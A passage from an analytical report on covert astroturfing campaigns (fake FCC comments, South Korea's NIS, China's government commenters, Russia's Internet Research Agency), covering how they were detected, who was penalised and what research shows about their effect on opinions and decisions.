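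Media Bridge replied that most Americans appear in some breached database, so a high match rate suggests that the people are real. That would explain a high overlap with breaches in general but not with this one. No other major uploader's comments overlapped with it by more than 50%. BuzzFeed News checked individual comments and found that the names and street addresses matched the stolen records exactly, including addresses with underscores instead of spaces. The signatories included two Democratic members of Congress who opposed the repeal and a Luke Skywalker of Marietta, Georgia. Almost all of the names in the other 6% had also appeared on comments in a 2016 FCC proceeding about cable boxes. Of about 100,000 names from that earlier proceeding, 99.9% turned up again.

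This method exposed LCX because the company had used stolen data. A firm that copied names from its own marketing lists would have left no such match, so outside analysts would probably have had more trouble proving Fluent's much larger contribution.

State legislators could spot forged letters sent through LCX more easily, because they knew some of the supposed senders. In South Carolina in 2018, Gary Simrill, the House majority leader, got a form letter about an energy merger in a close friend's name. He called the friend, who had not sent it. A Texas legislator received a letter in favour of school vouchers in the name of his predecessor, a known opponent of vouchers. LCX's records for the Texas campaign were also implausible. People had supposedly signed as often at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m., and all 11 signatories from the small town of Keene had used internet addresses belonging to a Major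 League Baseball company in New York.

Investigators needed legal powers to show who had paid for the net neutrality comments and why. New York's attorney general began investigating in 2017, and complained that November that the FCC was not responding to requests for information. The office subpoenaed more than a dozen organisations and people, and analysed tens of thousands of internal emails, planning documents, invoices and bank records, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Fake Comments* (2021). The emails revealed the plan to give Pai cover, and the lead generators' data confirmed that they had made up people's consent.

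### Who paid penalties

Three lead generators settled with New York in 2021 and three more firms in 2023.

| Firm | Fake responses in the net neutrality campaign | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | about 4.8 million | $3.7 million |
| Opt-Intelligence and React2Media | about 580,000 together | $700,000 together |
| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 |
| Ifficient | more than 840,000 | $85,000 |

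The firms' totals add up to more than 8.5 million responses, probably because some firms were intermediaries and their totals include names that other firms supplied. The 2023 sums include $100,000 for the San Diego district attorney and $21,250 for Colorado. The 2021 settlements also required the companies to change how they run advocacy campaigns. The penalty per fake response varied widely. Lead ID paid a penalty of two cents for each response it fabricated, while the sponsor had spent an average of about 50 cents a comment. Intermediaries took a share of that money, but the penalty probably did not wipe out Lead ID's profit.

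The broadband companies paid no penalties. James's office found no evidence that they or their lobbying firm had "direct knowledge" of the fraud, and therefore did not find that they had broken New York law. Paying for the comments and hiding the industry's role did not by themselves violate it.

The companies still had reason to be suspicious. Press reports of people disowning their comments began in early May 2017, shortly after the campaign started submitting them. Broadband for America and its lobbying firm discussed and linked to those reports in emails, according to an extract from the attorney general's findings in Common Dreams (2021), yet the warnings went unheeded for months. In New Orleans, investigators judged Entergy by what it should have known, and the council that regulated the company could fine it. New York's test was more lenient toward a sponsor that did not ask questions.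 A long chain of subcontractors also makes it harder to prove what the sponsor knew. James asked lawmakers to strengthen the law against deceptive and unauthorised comments, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

### What the FCC made of the comments

Federal officials say they weigh the substance of comments, not the quantity. If so, a million copies of one argument should count no more than one, and the fraud should not have affected the decision. But agencies often publish tallies, and the industry's planners clearly expected Pai to find a large number useful.

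Pai later cited comment numbers, but not the ones they had paid for. In December 2018 Jessica Rosenworcel, a Democratic commissioner, accused the FCC of hiding what it knew about fraud in the proceeding. Pai replied that half a million comments from Russian email addresses, and nearly eight million from addresses linked to a fake-email service, had supported her side (Fortune, 2018). He was right that many fake comments had favoured net neutrality, but he left out the millions of fakes that favoured repeal.

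The commission had repealed the net neutrality rules on 14 December 2017 by three votes to two, with Republicans in favour and Democrats against. Three weeks earlier, Kao had estimated that 99.7% of the comments that were neither duplicated nor prewritten supported keeping the rules. Commenters choose to take part, so his estimate did not measure public opinion. In the previous round of comments, the conservative group American Commitment had gathered nearly 800,000 against net neutrality and claimed a "landslide". The commission, which then had a Democratic majority, adopted the rules anyway, also by three votes to two.

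## Government campaigns on social media, and how hidden campaigns were exposed

The contractors who sent comments to the FCC in bulk needed each name only once, but a government that wants favourable posts every day needs people to run accounts for months. Those people need instructions, supervisors and wages, so a covert influence operation (a campaign to shape politics that hides who is behind it) can leave office records as well as posts. Three such operations are unusually well documented, through court files in South Korea, leaked emails in China, and, for a Russian company, an American indictment and data from the social media platforms it used.

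### South Korea's intelligence service

South Korean law bars the National Intelligence Service (NIS) from taking part in politics. In 2009, under the conservative president Lee Myung-bak, the agency set up a formal unit to post political comments online. More than 70 full-time officers ran it, according to Kwon's *Cyber Squad Chart* (2018). By 2012 they had hired more than 3,500 civilians for a total of over $3 million a year, or roughly $850 each. The agency's own investigators later confirmed that up to 30 teams had worked for more than two years on Twitter and on web portals. SecurityWeek's *South Korea Spy Agency Admits Attempting to Rig Election* reports that the teams' task was to spread pro-government opinions and portray criticism as the work of North Korean sympathisers.

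On 11 December 2012, eight days before a presidential election, an opposition politician found an agent of South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) in an office used for the covert campaign. The agent locked herself in for more than 40 hours and deleted over 180 files, but prosecutors recovered emails from her two computers that listed Twitter accounts, passwords, instructions and the agents responsible. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs how the campaign worked from the 1,008 account names in the court's files and the agents' testimony.

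The agents met every day to receive their tasks, then went to internet cafés so that nobody could trace the posts to the agency's internet addresses. About 30 of them ran the listed accounts, and they often created 20 or more accounts at once. They regularly reported how many tweets they had sent, followers they had gained and messages from right-wing commentators they had reshared. The chief officer also had the passwords and could look at the accounts directly.

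These checks rewarded volume, and supervisors do not seem to have given agents any reason to make an account resemble a real person. Agents could also inflate their results. Many created one or two main accounts and used their others to reshare the main accounts' posts. About 40% of the retweets that the known accounts received came from inside the campaign.

Estimates of the campaign's size differ. In December 2013 prosecutors attributed about 22 million tweets over two years to the agency and its contractors, roughly 30% of all election-related content on Twitter. Keller and colleagues used a 10% sample of Twitter from the last seven months of 2012 to estimate that the campaign could have posted more than 7 million original tweets in that period, just over 1% of all original tweets in Korean. The two totals are roughly compatible, but the 30% looks high. The accounts in the court's files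 wrote only 1.3% of the political tweets in the sample, so for the 30% to be right, nearly all of the operation would have to be missing from those files. Some of it certainly was missing, because the judge had refused to admit tweets from 400 more accounts that prosecutors suspected.

### China's government commenters

In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 social media posts from the emails. They found little support for the claims that the Chinese government paid ordinary people half a yuan a post and that these people argued with its critics online. Journalists and academics had long believed both claims, and the supposed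 rate gave the commenters their nickname, the "50 cent party".

More than 200 government offices, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court, wrote almost all of the posts. Their staff sent copies to the propaganda office to claim credit. King and colleagues found no evidence that staff were paid per post or received any extra pay. They think commenting was probably part of these employees' jobs. If so, the campaign mainly took up staff time, and nobody has found a budget for it. They also looked for signs of automation and concluded that people had written the posts.

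Almost none of the posts argued with anyone. About 80% were what King and colleagues call cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and another 14% offered uncontroversial praise or suggestions. The pattern was similar among likely government commenters in 100 randomly chosen counties elsewhere in China. Of their posts, 64% were cheerleading, and only about 8% argued a case or taunted foreign countries. By contrast, arguments or taunts made up 65% of a sample of 128 posts by people whom other social media users had accused of belonging to the 50 cent party.

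The posts came in bursts. The largest, of more than 18,000, coincided with Qingming, a festival for honouring the dead when people have often protested. Another followed deadly riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region. At 5:30 that afternoon the propaganda office circulated three popular posts about the unrest. By 8 p.m. it was reporting to its superiors that it had created hundreds of posts, on topics such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream".

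King and colleagues infer that the government wanted to distract people from anything that might bring crowds onto the streets. The response to the riots is good evidence for this. The bursts around festivals and party meetings are weaker evidence, since a propaganda office would be busy then anyway. The emails contained instructions for commenters to "promote unity and stability through positive publicity", which fits both distraction and ordinary propaganda. King and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

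Their best-known result is that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year. They reached it in four steps:

1. They counted the leaked posts from a single year, which came to 30,215.
2. They estimated how much of the district's activity the leak had missed. The emails included 202 accounts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, that posted almost nothing but government material. A search for accounts that had interacted with the district government's page and had ten or fewer followers turned up another 829. If the leak contained the same fraction of posts as of accounts, the true total was 30,215 × 1,031 ÷ 202, or about 154,000.
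3. They divided this by the number of internet users in the district, which gave 0.53 posts per user.
4. They scaled the result up to Jiangxi province, and from there to China's 618 million internet users.

The last step is inconsistent. At 0.53 posts per user, 618 million users would mean about 328 million posts, not 448 million. The total is higher because the calculation uses about 20 million internet users for Jiangxi when scaling up from the district, but 14.7 million when scaling up to the country.

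The second step adds more uncertainty, because every ordinary citizen wrongly counted as a government commenter inflates the total. To test their classification, the researchers posed as ordinary users and sent private messages asking people whether they had experience of "online commenting", the government's own term for the work. Of the suspected commenters who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of known commenters from the leak and 19% of other users. This supports their method of identifying commenters, although only 6.5% of the people they contacted replied. The estimate still assumes that one district is representative of the whole country. Hundreds of millions of posts a year is a reasonable estimate, but the exact figure is uncertain.

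### Russia's Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg whose employees posted under false identities, first for Russian audiences and from 2014 for Americans too. In February 2018 a US grand jury indicted the company, 13 Russians, and two firms controlled by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin that had allegedly financed it. According to the indictment, the company employed hundreds of people, and more than 80 of them were working on the American project by July 2016. By that September the monthly budget exceeded 73 million roubles, or about $1.25 million, though this also covered work aimed at Russia and other countries.

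Employees posed as many kinds of Americans, including Black Lives Matter activists and Trump supporters. Supervisors checked their work, and the indictment quotes a review that criticised one employee for a "low number of posts" attacking Hillary Clinton. Facebook later found that some 470 of the company's accounts and pages had published about 80,000 posts from 2015 to 2017. Twitter identified 3,814 accounts, which had posted about 176,000 tweets in the ten weeks before the 2016 election.

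The company put more effort into its characters than the South Korean agents did, but its employees also took shortcuts. *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter* (Stier, Keller and colleagues, 2020) reports that accounts posing as left-wing activists and accounts posing as conservatives posted 1,661 identical tweets. Some of these came from a debate both sets of accounts had joined about the lack of black nominees for the Oscars.

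### How shared habits give accounts away

Researchers used to search for hidden campaigns mainly by looking for bots, which they often defined as accounts that posted more than 50 times a day. That rule would have caught only 94 of the 702 known NIS accounts in Keller and colleagues' Twitter sample. Stier and colleagues found that the share of accounts that posted this often ranged from 0 to 18% across eight campaigns. People ran most of the other accounts, at least some of the time.

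Keller and colleagues instead compared accounts with one another, looking for the coordination traces that paid workers leave when they take short cuts.

The NIS accounts posted mostly during the working day and less at weekends, when ordinary Koreans posted more. Their activity also dropped suddenly after 11 December, just as other users were becoming more active before the election. Schoch and colleagues found a similar weekly pattern in the campaigns that Twitter had released, though the dip fell on Fridays in campaigns linked to Muslim-majority countries. The Internet Research Agency ran a night shift to match American time zones, but its accounts still tended to be busiest during office hours in St Petersburg. Many real people also post during working hours, so this pattern is only weak evidence of a hidden campaign.

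Simultaneous copying is a stronger sign of coordination. Two accounts co-tweet when they post the same original text within a minute of each other, and co-retweet when they reshare the same message within a minute of each other. Two strangers who follow the same newspaper might co-retweet by chance, so Schoch and colleagues counted co-retweeting only if a pair had done it at least ten times. They linked every pair of accounts that met either test and flagged every account with a link.

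Suppose Brightcup, the hypothetical cup manufacturer fighting a 25-cent fee, runs Twitter accounts for four fake residents named Rosa, Joe, Priya and Mark. Hana and Luis are real residents.

| Accounts | What they did | Linked? |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa and Joe | Posted the same sentence about the fee in the same second | Yes, by co-tweeting |
| Joe and Priya | Posted that sentence 35 seconds apart | Yes, by co-tweeting |
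| Priya and Mark | Reshared the same 12 messages, each time within a minute of each other | Yes, by co-retweeting |
| Joe and Hana | Hana liked Joe's sentence and copied it nine hours later | No |
| Hana and Luis | Reshared the same news story within a minute of each other, once | No |

The method flags all four fake residents and neither of the real ones. Mark never wrote about the fee, so a search for copied sentences alone would have missed him. If the researchers had allowed ten hours between posts instead of one minute, they would also have flagged Hana, a real resident whom the campaign had persuaded.

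The real NIS accounts behaved much like Rosa and Joe. Of about 100,000 original tweets from these accounts in the sample, some 45,000 had the same text as a tweet from another NIS account. More than half of the matches were posted in the same second, because agents used software that could post from several accounts at once. Stier and colleagues counted 153,632 instances of two NIS accounts co-tweeting, compared with none in a similar-sized group of ordinary Korean users. When Keller and colleagues drew the links as a network, the clusters largely matched the court's record of which agent ran which accounts.

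Keller and colleagues then searched the rest of the sample and found 834 more suspicious accounts. They cannot prove that the NIS ran these accounts. However, fewer than 10% were still active at a later check, compared with 40% of ordinary accounts, and the NIS had shut down nearly all of its known accounts. In a separate test, the researchers set aside a fifth of the known accounts, used the others to search for them, and found 85%.

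Schoch and colleagues tested the method on the 33 campaigns in their collection with at least 50,000 tweets. It found an average of 74% of a campaign's accounts, and more than 80% for the Internet Research Agency's American campaign. To see how often the method would flag real people, they tested it on users from the same country who were about as active as the campaign's accounts and, as a harder test, on people who had used the same hashtags in the same weeks. In the American case, it flagged about 1% of ordinary users.

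They also examined a German campaign in which influencers and ordinary users encouraged others to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Its participants co-tweeted and co-retweeted about as rarely as random users did. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one movement, whose supporters were writing personal messages. A trade union that asked its members to post a ready-made text at noon would look much more like an astroturfing campaign.

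### The false-positive problem

A 1% error rate produces few false accusations in a small comparison group but many on a whole platform. If 1,000 campaign accounts are hidden among a million ordinary users, a method that catches 80% of the fakes will find 800 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the real users, that adds 10,000 people, and only about 7% of the flagged accounts will belong to the campaign.

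The error rate can also rise with the size of the search, because a larger group contains more pairs of people who might post the same thing by chance. Schoch and colleagues used small comparison groups and could allow several hours between posts before false alarms became common. When Keller and colleagues searched their whole Korean sample, the number of suspects began to rise steeply at a window of nine or ten minutes, as the search flagged more ordinary users.

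Even with a window of one minute, the Korean search needed human judgement. The largest cluster of co-tweeting accounts had 730 members, of which only 68 were on the court's list. Other clusters were bots posting about unrelated subjects, or accounts sending stock phrases such as a request to follow them back. The researchers read these and discarded them. A platform could use the method to decide which accounts to investigate, but suspending every account it flagged would silence many real people.

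### From finding the fakes to proving who paid

Signs of coordination can show that accounts belong to the same campaign, but not who is paying for it. Twitter could name a sponsor when it released its data because it had other evidence, such as internet addresses and information from law enforcement. Outside researchers usually cannot check such evidence.

Even with the passwords and the agents' testimony, the South Korean courts took more than five years to settle who was responsible. Won Sei-hoon had directed the NIS from 2009 to 2013. In February 2015 an appeal court sentenced him to three years, according to DW's *South Korea jails former spy chief* (2015). That July the Supreme Court ordered a new trial. The court found no explicit link between Won's instructions and the work files and hundreds of Twitter accounts in evidence, according to Snopes' *South Korean Agency Confirms Efforts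 to Sway 2012 Election* (2017). Moon Jae-in, the candidate whom the campaign had attacked, came to power in 2017, and his government ordered an investigation of the NIS that Won's former allies called politically motivated. In August 2017 the agency admitted what it had done.

The Supreme Court finally upheld Won's four-year sentence in April 2018, with 11 of 13 justices in favour, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lesson from the ruling*. It took until January 2026 for the court to uphold the convictions of two of President Lee's former aides for using a military security unit in a similar operation, according to Financial News' *Supreme Court upholds conviction of Blue House staff* (2026).

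In China, the emails show which offices wrote the posts, but not how high up the orders originated. King and colleagues point to a meeting in late February 2014 at which Xi called for better guidance of online opinion. Zhanggong's commenters usually created about eight accounts a month, but created 156 that February. The increase suggests direction from the top, although many of the accounts may predate Xi's speech because the meeting came at the end of the month.

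The case against the Internet Research Agency has never gone to trial. The individual defendants stayed out of reach of American courts, and in 2020 the Justice Department dropped the charges against Prigozhin's firms shortly before their trial was due to start. Prigozhin denied involvement for years, but in November 2022 he said he had interfered in American elections, and a few months later he said he had founded the agency.

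### How ten campaigns came to light

The table compares these three operations with the earlier cases. It shows when the first sign of deception reached anyone outside the campaign and when evidence tied the campaign to its sponsor. Both times are measured from the start of the activity in the left-hand column.

| Campaign | First sign outside the campaign | Time | Evidence of the sponsor's role | Time |
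|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA's Congress for Cultural Freedom, 1950 | Newspaper report | 16 years | Same report | 16 years |
| CIA funding of the student association, early 1950s | Former staff member, through a magazine | 15 years | Same source | 15 years |
| Testimony for Citizens for a Free Kuwait, October 1990 | Journalist who identified the witness | 15 months | Public register of foreign agents | None |
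| Philip Morris's science coalition, 1993 | Whistleblowers and lawsuits | About 5 years | Company files | About 5 years |
| Coal industry letters, June 2009 | Firm's admission to a group whose name it had used | About a month | Congressional inquiry | 4 months |
| Entergy's paid crowd, October 2017 | Participant who told a friend | Days | Participants' evidence to reporters, then an official inquiry | 7 months or more |
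| Net neutrality comments, spring 2017 | Reporters who called the supposed authors, and analysts who found repeated text | Weeks | State subpoenas | 4 years |
| South Korea's NIS, 2009 | Politician who found an agent at work | More than 3 years | Agents' emails, then trials | 9 years |
| Zhanggong's commenters, by February 2013 | Leaked emails | At least 22 months | Same emails | At least 22 months |
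| Internet Research Agency's American work, 2014 | Leaked emails and former employees | About a year | Platform records, then an indictment | 3 to 4 years |

Insiders or their documents provided the first sign of a hidden campaign in at least half of these ten cases. The people whose names a campaign had used were also important, because they could say that they had written nothing. Data analysis helped expose the net neutrality comments, but it did not expose any of the ten campaigns by itself.

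That tally probably understates how often data analysis exposes campaigns. These cases are famous because insiders talked or investigators obtained documents, whereas few people remember the dozens of campaigns that Twitter found itself. The table also can't show how long campaigns typically stay hidden, because it leaves out every campaign that is still secret.

Hidden campaigns seem to stay secret longer when fewer people know the truth. The CIA let only a few people in each organisation know where the money came from, and its secret lasted about fifteen years. Entergy's contractors needed dozens of actors, and one of them told a friend within days. The CIA's secret may also have lasted because reporters in the 1950s had far fewer ways to trace money or check identities.

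Operators were also exposed by their own carelessness. Perriello's staff spotted the forged NAACP letters because they resembled another forgery, LCX copied names from a stolen database that a journalist could also search, and NIS agents emailed one another lists of their accounts and passwords. Better preparation could have prevented these mistakes, but a subpoena or a dissatisfied employee can expose even a careful operation. Subpoenas and official inquiries also produced much of the best evidence about sponsors, so it often arrived years after the first suspicions.

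Even when a campaign was discovered early, people did not necessarily act on it in time. The president of the coal coalition knew about the forged letters the day before the House voted, but the members who had received them did not. Reporters found fake net neutrality comments seven months before the FCC's vote, and the commission went ahead. In South Korea, the news broke during the election campaign. Three days before the vote, an hour after the final television debate, the police announced that they had found no comments by the NIS agent about Moon. He lost by about 3.5 percentage points. Four months later, according to Philstar's *SKorea rattled by spy agency's political interference* (2013), the police reversed themselves and said that the agent and a colleague had posted more than 120 political comments.

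## Whether hidden campaigns changed opinions and decisions

The South Korean court files record what the NIS agents posted, but not whether it turned any voters against Moon. Researchers have studied the effect of hidden campaigns in two main ways. Some ran experiments in which they showed volunteers fake grassroots material, and found that it affected their opinions. Others surveyed Twitter users, checked which of them had come across the Internet Research Agency's accounts, and found no effect they could distinguish from zero. Both results are probably right, because fake material can shift the views of people who read it, but most Twitter users saw very little of the Russian material.

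### Experiments with fake grassroots material

Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, tested messages from three real organisations they classed as front groups. The National Wetlands Coalition opposed limits on developing wetlands, Citizens for Better Medicare opposed federal control of drug prices, and Keep America Beautiful opposed regulation to reduce litter. Each group's name suggested that it supported the goal of the regulation it opposed.

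The 204 participants were students at three American universities. Each began with a favourable view of government action on the issue they were assigned. The experiment took four weeks:

1. The students rated government action on the issue, the front group and one of its corporate sponsors, without learning that the two were connected.
2. A group of 116 students read a general warning about front groups, and the other 88 read an unrelated article.
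3. All of them read a press release of about 440 words from the front group, then gave their ratings again.
4. They read a news story that revealed the sponsor and the group's real aims, and gave their ratings a final time.

The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | At the start | After the press release | After the news story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government action, students without a warning | 5.51 | 5.13 | 5.27 |
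| Government action, students with a warning | 5.62 | 5.45 | 5.70 |
| Credibility of the front group, all students | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Credibility of the sponsor, all students | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |

Among students who received no warning, support for government action fell by 0.38 points, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. A drop of that size would move a student from the middle of the group to about 39th out of 100, counting from the least supportive.

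Pfau and colleagues conclude that exposure "totally negates the influence of front-group campaigns". The average for all 204 students supports this, since it fell from 5.57 to 5.31 and then recovered to 5.52. But more than half of those students had read the warning. The 88 who had not read it regained only 0.14 of the 0.38 points they had lost. The group is small, so the shortfall could be due to chance, but it fits other research. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, a review of experiments, describes Thorson's work on "belief echoes", in which a false claim still affects people's attitudes after they accept that it is false.

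Every student read the press release, so the experiment had no comparison group to show how attitudes would have changed without it. The researchers had also picked students with favourable views, some of whom had probably scored unusually high by chance and would have scored lower the next time anyway. But this can't easily explain why support rose again after the news story, so the press release probably had some effect.

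The experiment also had no group that read the same press release under the sponsor's own name. The students may have responded to its arguments, which Exxon-Mobil or Merck could have made openly. At the start, they even rated the companies as slightly more credible than the front groups, but a student may trust Pepsi-Cola in general and still discount what it says about litter laws. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a front group's message, and the disguise may account for only part of that effect.

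The study also can't show how long the effect would have lasted, because the students gave their ratings right after reading. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that students' political views are unusually changeable and that people pay more attention to a message when someone hands it to them than they normally would.

Later experiments tested whether forged comments from supposed citizens could change opinions. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2020), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, showed pro-Russian comments to 2,353 people and measured their opinions on three issues. The comments changed people's opinions and made people less certain of their views, even when they had read a warning beforehand. The experiment supports the conclusion that forged comments can influence people who are shown them. EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian propaganda, summarised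 the research more broadly as showing that "disinformation works".

Zerback and Töpfl found in an experiment that a few comments could distort how readers perceived public opinion. They placed the comments beneath online news items about chemical attacks in Syria, interference in the 2016 American election, and the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. Few readers could check any of these stories, and most had little idea what other people thought about them. Readers would weigh a forged comment about a local school against what they had already heard from their neighbours.

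### How much of the Russian campaign people saw

Participants in an experiment are certain to see the material, but a real campaign has to reach people among everything else they read. *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. They had answered the same survey in October and November 2017 for another project. Twitter then gave the researchers a list of 4,256 accounts belonging to the Internet Research Agency.

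About 19% of the participants had interacted with one of these accounts at some point. Bail and colleagues defined interaction broadly to include liking a post, following an account, or following somebody who mentioned one. But only 44 people interacted for the first time between the two surveys, so that the researchers could compare their views before and after. They compared these 44 with 1,106 people who had never interacted and found no significant difference on any of six measures, including feelings about the other party, political ideology and the number of political accounts each person followed.

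With 44 people in one group, a simple comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The press release in Pfau's experiment had a smaller effect, so Bail and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of similar size.

They partly solved this problem with older survey data, collected between February 2016 and April 2018. This gave them 213 people who had interacted with the accounts, enough to detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. They again found no difference, even among people who had interacted three or more times. However, the only survey question available for the whole period was where people placed themselves on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative. A person can change their mind about a candidate, or decide to stay home on election day, without moving on that scale.

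The main comparison also came a year after the election. By then, Twitter had suspended many of the accounts, which cut the number active on a typical day from about 300 to 100.

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) used surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users from April to October 2016, plus a follow-up that asked how each person had voted. They also collected about 1.2 billion posts that the accounts these people followed had made in the eight months before the 2016 election, and used Twitter's list of Internet Research Agency accounts to identify the agency's posts.

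By their estimate, at least one of the agency's posts could have reached 32 million American Twitter users, but most of those people had very few of the posts in their feeds. The participants' feeds contained roughly 677,000 of the agency's posts over eight months. About 15 people, or 1% of the participants, accounted for 70% of that exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. The remaining 90% had about 13,500 posts in their feeds, an average of ten each.

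In the last month of the campaign, the average participant's feed contained about four posts a day from the agency, compared with 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media. The median was zero, so the average of four overstates what a typical participant's feed contained. These figures are also upper limits on what people read, because Eady and colleagues knew only what had appeared in their feeds.

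If the aim was to win votes for Trump, the posts also reached the wrong people. Participants who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Few people followed the agency's accounts, and by election day, 75% to 80% of the exposure came from ordinary users who had shared the posts.

### What the null results can rule out

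Eady and colleagues looked for changes in people's ideology and their positions on eight issues, such as Trump's proposed border wall. They also checked whether people had come to see the two candidates as further apart. They found no meaningful relationship between these changes and the number of the agency's posts in a person's feed.

A result like this can mean that there was no effect or that the study was too small to find one, so the researchers tested how large an effect their data could exclude. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, they could reject a relationship stronger than 0.2 standard deviations. That excludes a dramatic effect, but the limit is high. In a large field experiment they cite, targeted advertisements on political issues shifted opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations. The Russian posts could have had an effect many times larger than that without the study detecting it.

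Their estimates for voting are more precise. They compared how people voted with how they would have been expected to vote if none of the agency's posts had reached them. The best estimate was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points toward him. Eady and colleagues compare this with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin. To win the election, Clinton would have had to overturn a margin at least that large.

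Someone who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so a shift of 0.78 points would change it by 1.56. But the estimate applies only to Twitter users, about 21% of American adults. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, the most favourable case for Trump was a gain of about a third of a point (1.56 × 0.21), less than half his margin in Wisconsin. The agency's Twitter posts are therefore unlikely to have decided the election, unless they were much more common or more persuasive in Wisconsin than elsewhere.

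This conclusion covers only part of the Russian operation. Facebook estimated that the agency's material could have reached 126 million of its users over two years, and Eady and colleagues had no data on those users. They also did not study the hacking of politicians' emails. Because most of the exposure was among committed Republicans, their results are weak evidence of how the same posts would have affected undecided voters.

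One study does report an effect on betting odds for the 2016 election. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022) uses Russian public holidays as a natural experiment, because they should have no other connection with American politics. The agency's employees took those days off, and the suspicious English-language accounts that Twitter later removed posted about 35% less. On PredictIt, an American betting market, the Democrats' chance of winning rose by about one percentage point on Russian holidays, and the Republicans' chance fell by about the same. The pattern also appeared in a second market.

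This method cleverly avoids the problem that people choose which accounts to follow. But the result rests on only 15 holidays, the last on 12 June 2016, before either party had formally chosen its candidate. The researchers had to drop the one holiday that fell just before the election because the betting data around it were incomplete. The Democrats' odds peaked on the holiday itself, which would mean that traders reacted within hours to a brief lull in posting and then changed their minds. Almond and colleagues found no similar effect on the odds for the 2020 election, though their data covered only its earliest stages.

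Betting prices also reflect what traders expect other people to do. If the holiday effect is real, it may reflect a change in perceived public opinion rather than in anyone's vote. The evidence from individual Twitter users is more direct, so it should carry more weight in judging whether the posts changed votes.

### Why the experiments and the Twitter studies disagree

Much of the difference comes from how much attention people paid. Suppose that reading a front group's message shifts attitudes by 0.28 standard deviations, as it did for the students who got no warning, and that one Twitter user in ten reads a campaign's posts that carefully. The average shift across all users would be about 0.03 standard deviations, too small for either Twitter study to have detected. The experiment and the field data are therefore compatible, but estimating what a campaign achieved requires multiplying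 the experimental effect by the size of the attentive audience.

A hidden campaign's effect also depends on its subject. Most people have no firm opinion about wetlands policy, and the students heard only one side before giving their ratings. By contrast, American voters in 2016 heard about the presidential candidates every day, and most had already made up their minds. Open campaigns face the same obstacle, and Bail and colleagues cite a review of 49 field experiments which estimated that contact from campaigns in general elections changes no votes on average. Foreign employees posing as Americans had no obvious advantage over professional campaigners who knew the country. A hidden campaign probably has better prospects on an obscure regulation, particularly if the other side has no money to reply.

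Zerback and Töpfl asked what people thought the public believed, while the Twitter studies focused on people's own views and votes. A campaign could leave those views and votes unchanged and still discourage supporters of a policy from speaking up by making their opinion seem unpopular. Surveys like those of Bail and Eady would miss this effect unless they also measured how popular people thought their own opinions were.

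### Decisions by small groups of officials

A campaign aimed at officials may need to influence only a few people, while an election campaign has to influence thousands. The table shows the fewest people who would have had to switch sides to reverse four of the decisions from earlier cases, with the 2016 vote in Wisconsin for comparison.

| Decision | Result | Switches needed |
|---|---|---|
| FCC's repeal of net neutrality rules, 2017 | 3 to 2 | 1 |
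| Senate's authorisation of force against Iraq, 1991 | 52 to 47 | 3 |
| New Orleans council's approval of Entergy's plant, 2018 | 6 to 1 | 3 |
| House's passage of the Waxman-Markey bill, 2009 | 219 to 212 | 4 |
| Presidential vote in Wisconsin, 2016 | 0.77-point margin | More than 11,000 |

A close vote shows only that a campaign could have mattered. The coal coalition's side lost the House vote, the FCC's commissioners voted along party lines, and Entergy won the final vote without a paid crowd. Of the four decisions, the Senate vote is the one a campaign most plausibly changed, but there is no good evidence that deception reversed the result in any of them.

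Officials have a reason to respond even to a campaign that has not persuaded them. A council member who thinks a cup fee is good policy may still vote against it if forty letters lead her to think she would lose the next election over it. The letters only have to change her perception of public opinion, and a few forged comments changed readers' perceptions in Zerback and Töpfl's experiment. Those participants were ordinary readers, however, and officials have more ways to check. Perriello's office knew the local organisations and could telephone them. A legislative aide with a thousand emails from strangers can't check them as easily, and Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that aides often misjudge their constituents' views even without any forgery.

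Some sponsors, including the broadband industry, wanted to give officials political cover for a decision they already favoured. This can be worth paying for if an official might otherwise hesitate or accept a compromise. Its effect is very hard to measure because the official votes the same way with or without the campaign.

Campaigns can also influence the details of a policy. The rule on for-profit colleges survived the industry's campaign, but in a much weaker form. A study that recorded only whether the government adopted the rule would count this as a defeat for the colleges, although they gained a great deal. The students who campaigned for them were real, so the case is better evidence for the power of organised supporters than for that of fake ones.

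### Harm to honest advocates

Exposure damages the reputation of those responsible. In Pfau's experiment, the news story reduced the front groups' credibility to well below its starting level, and the sponsors' credibility fell too. Lock and Seele (2017) described different kinds of lobbying to participants, who reported little trust in an organisation that astroturfed. Neither experiment tested whether people also lost trust in honest groups that campaigned on the same issue.

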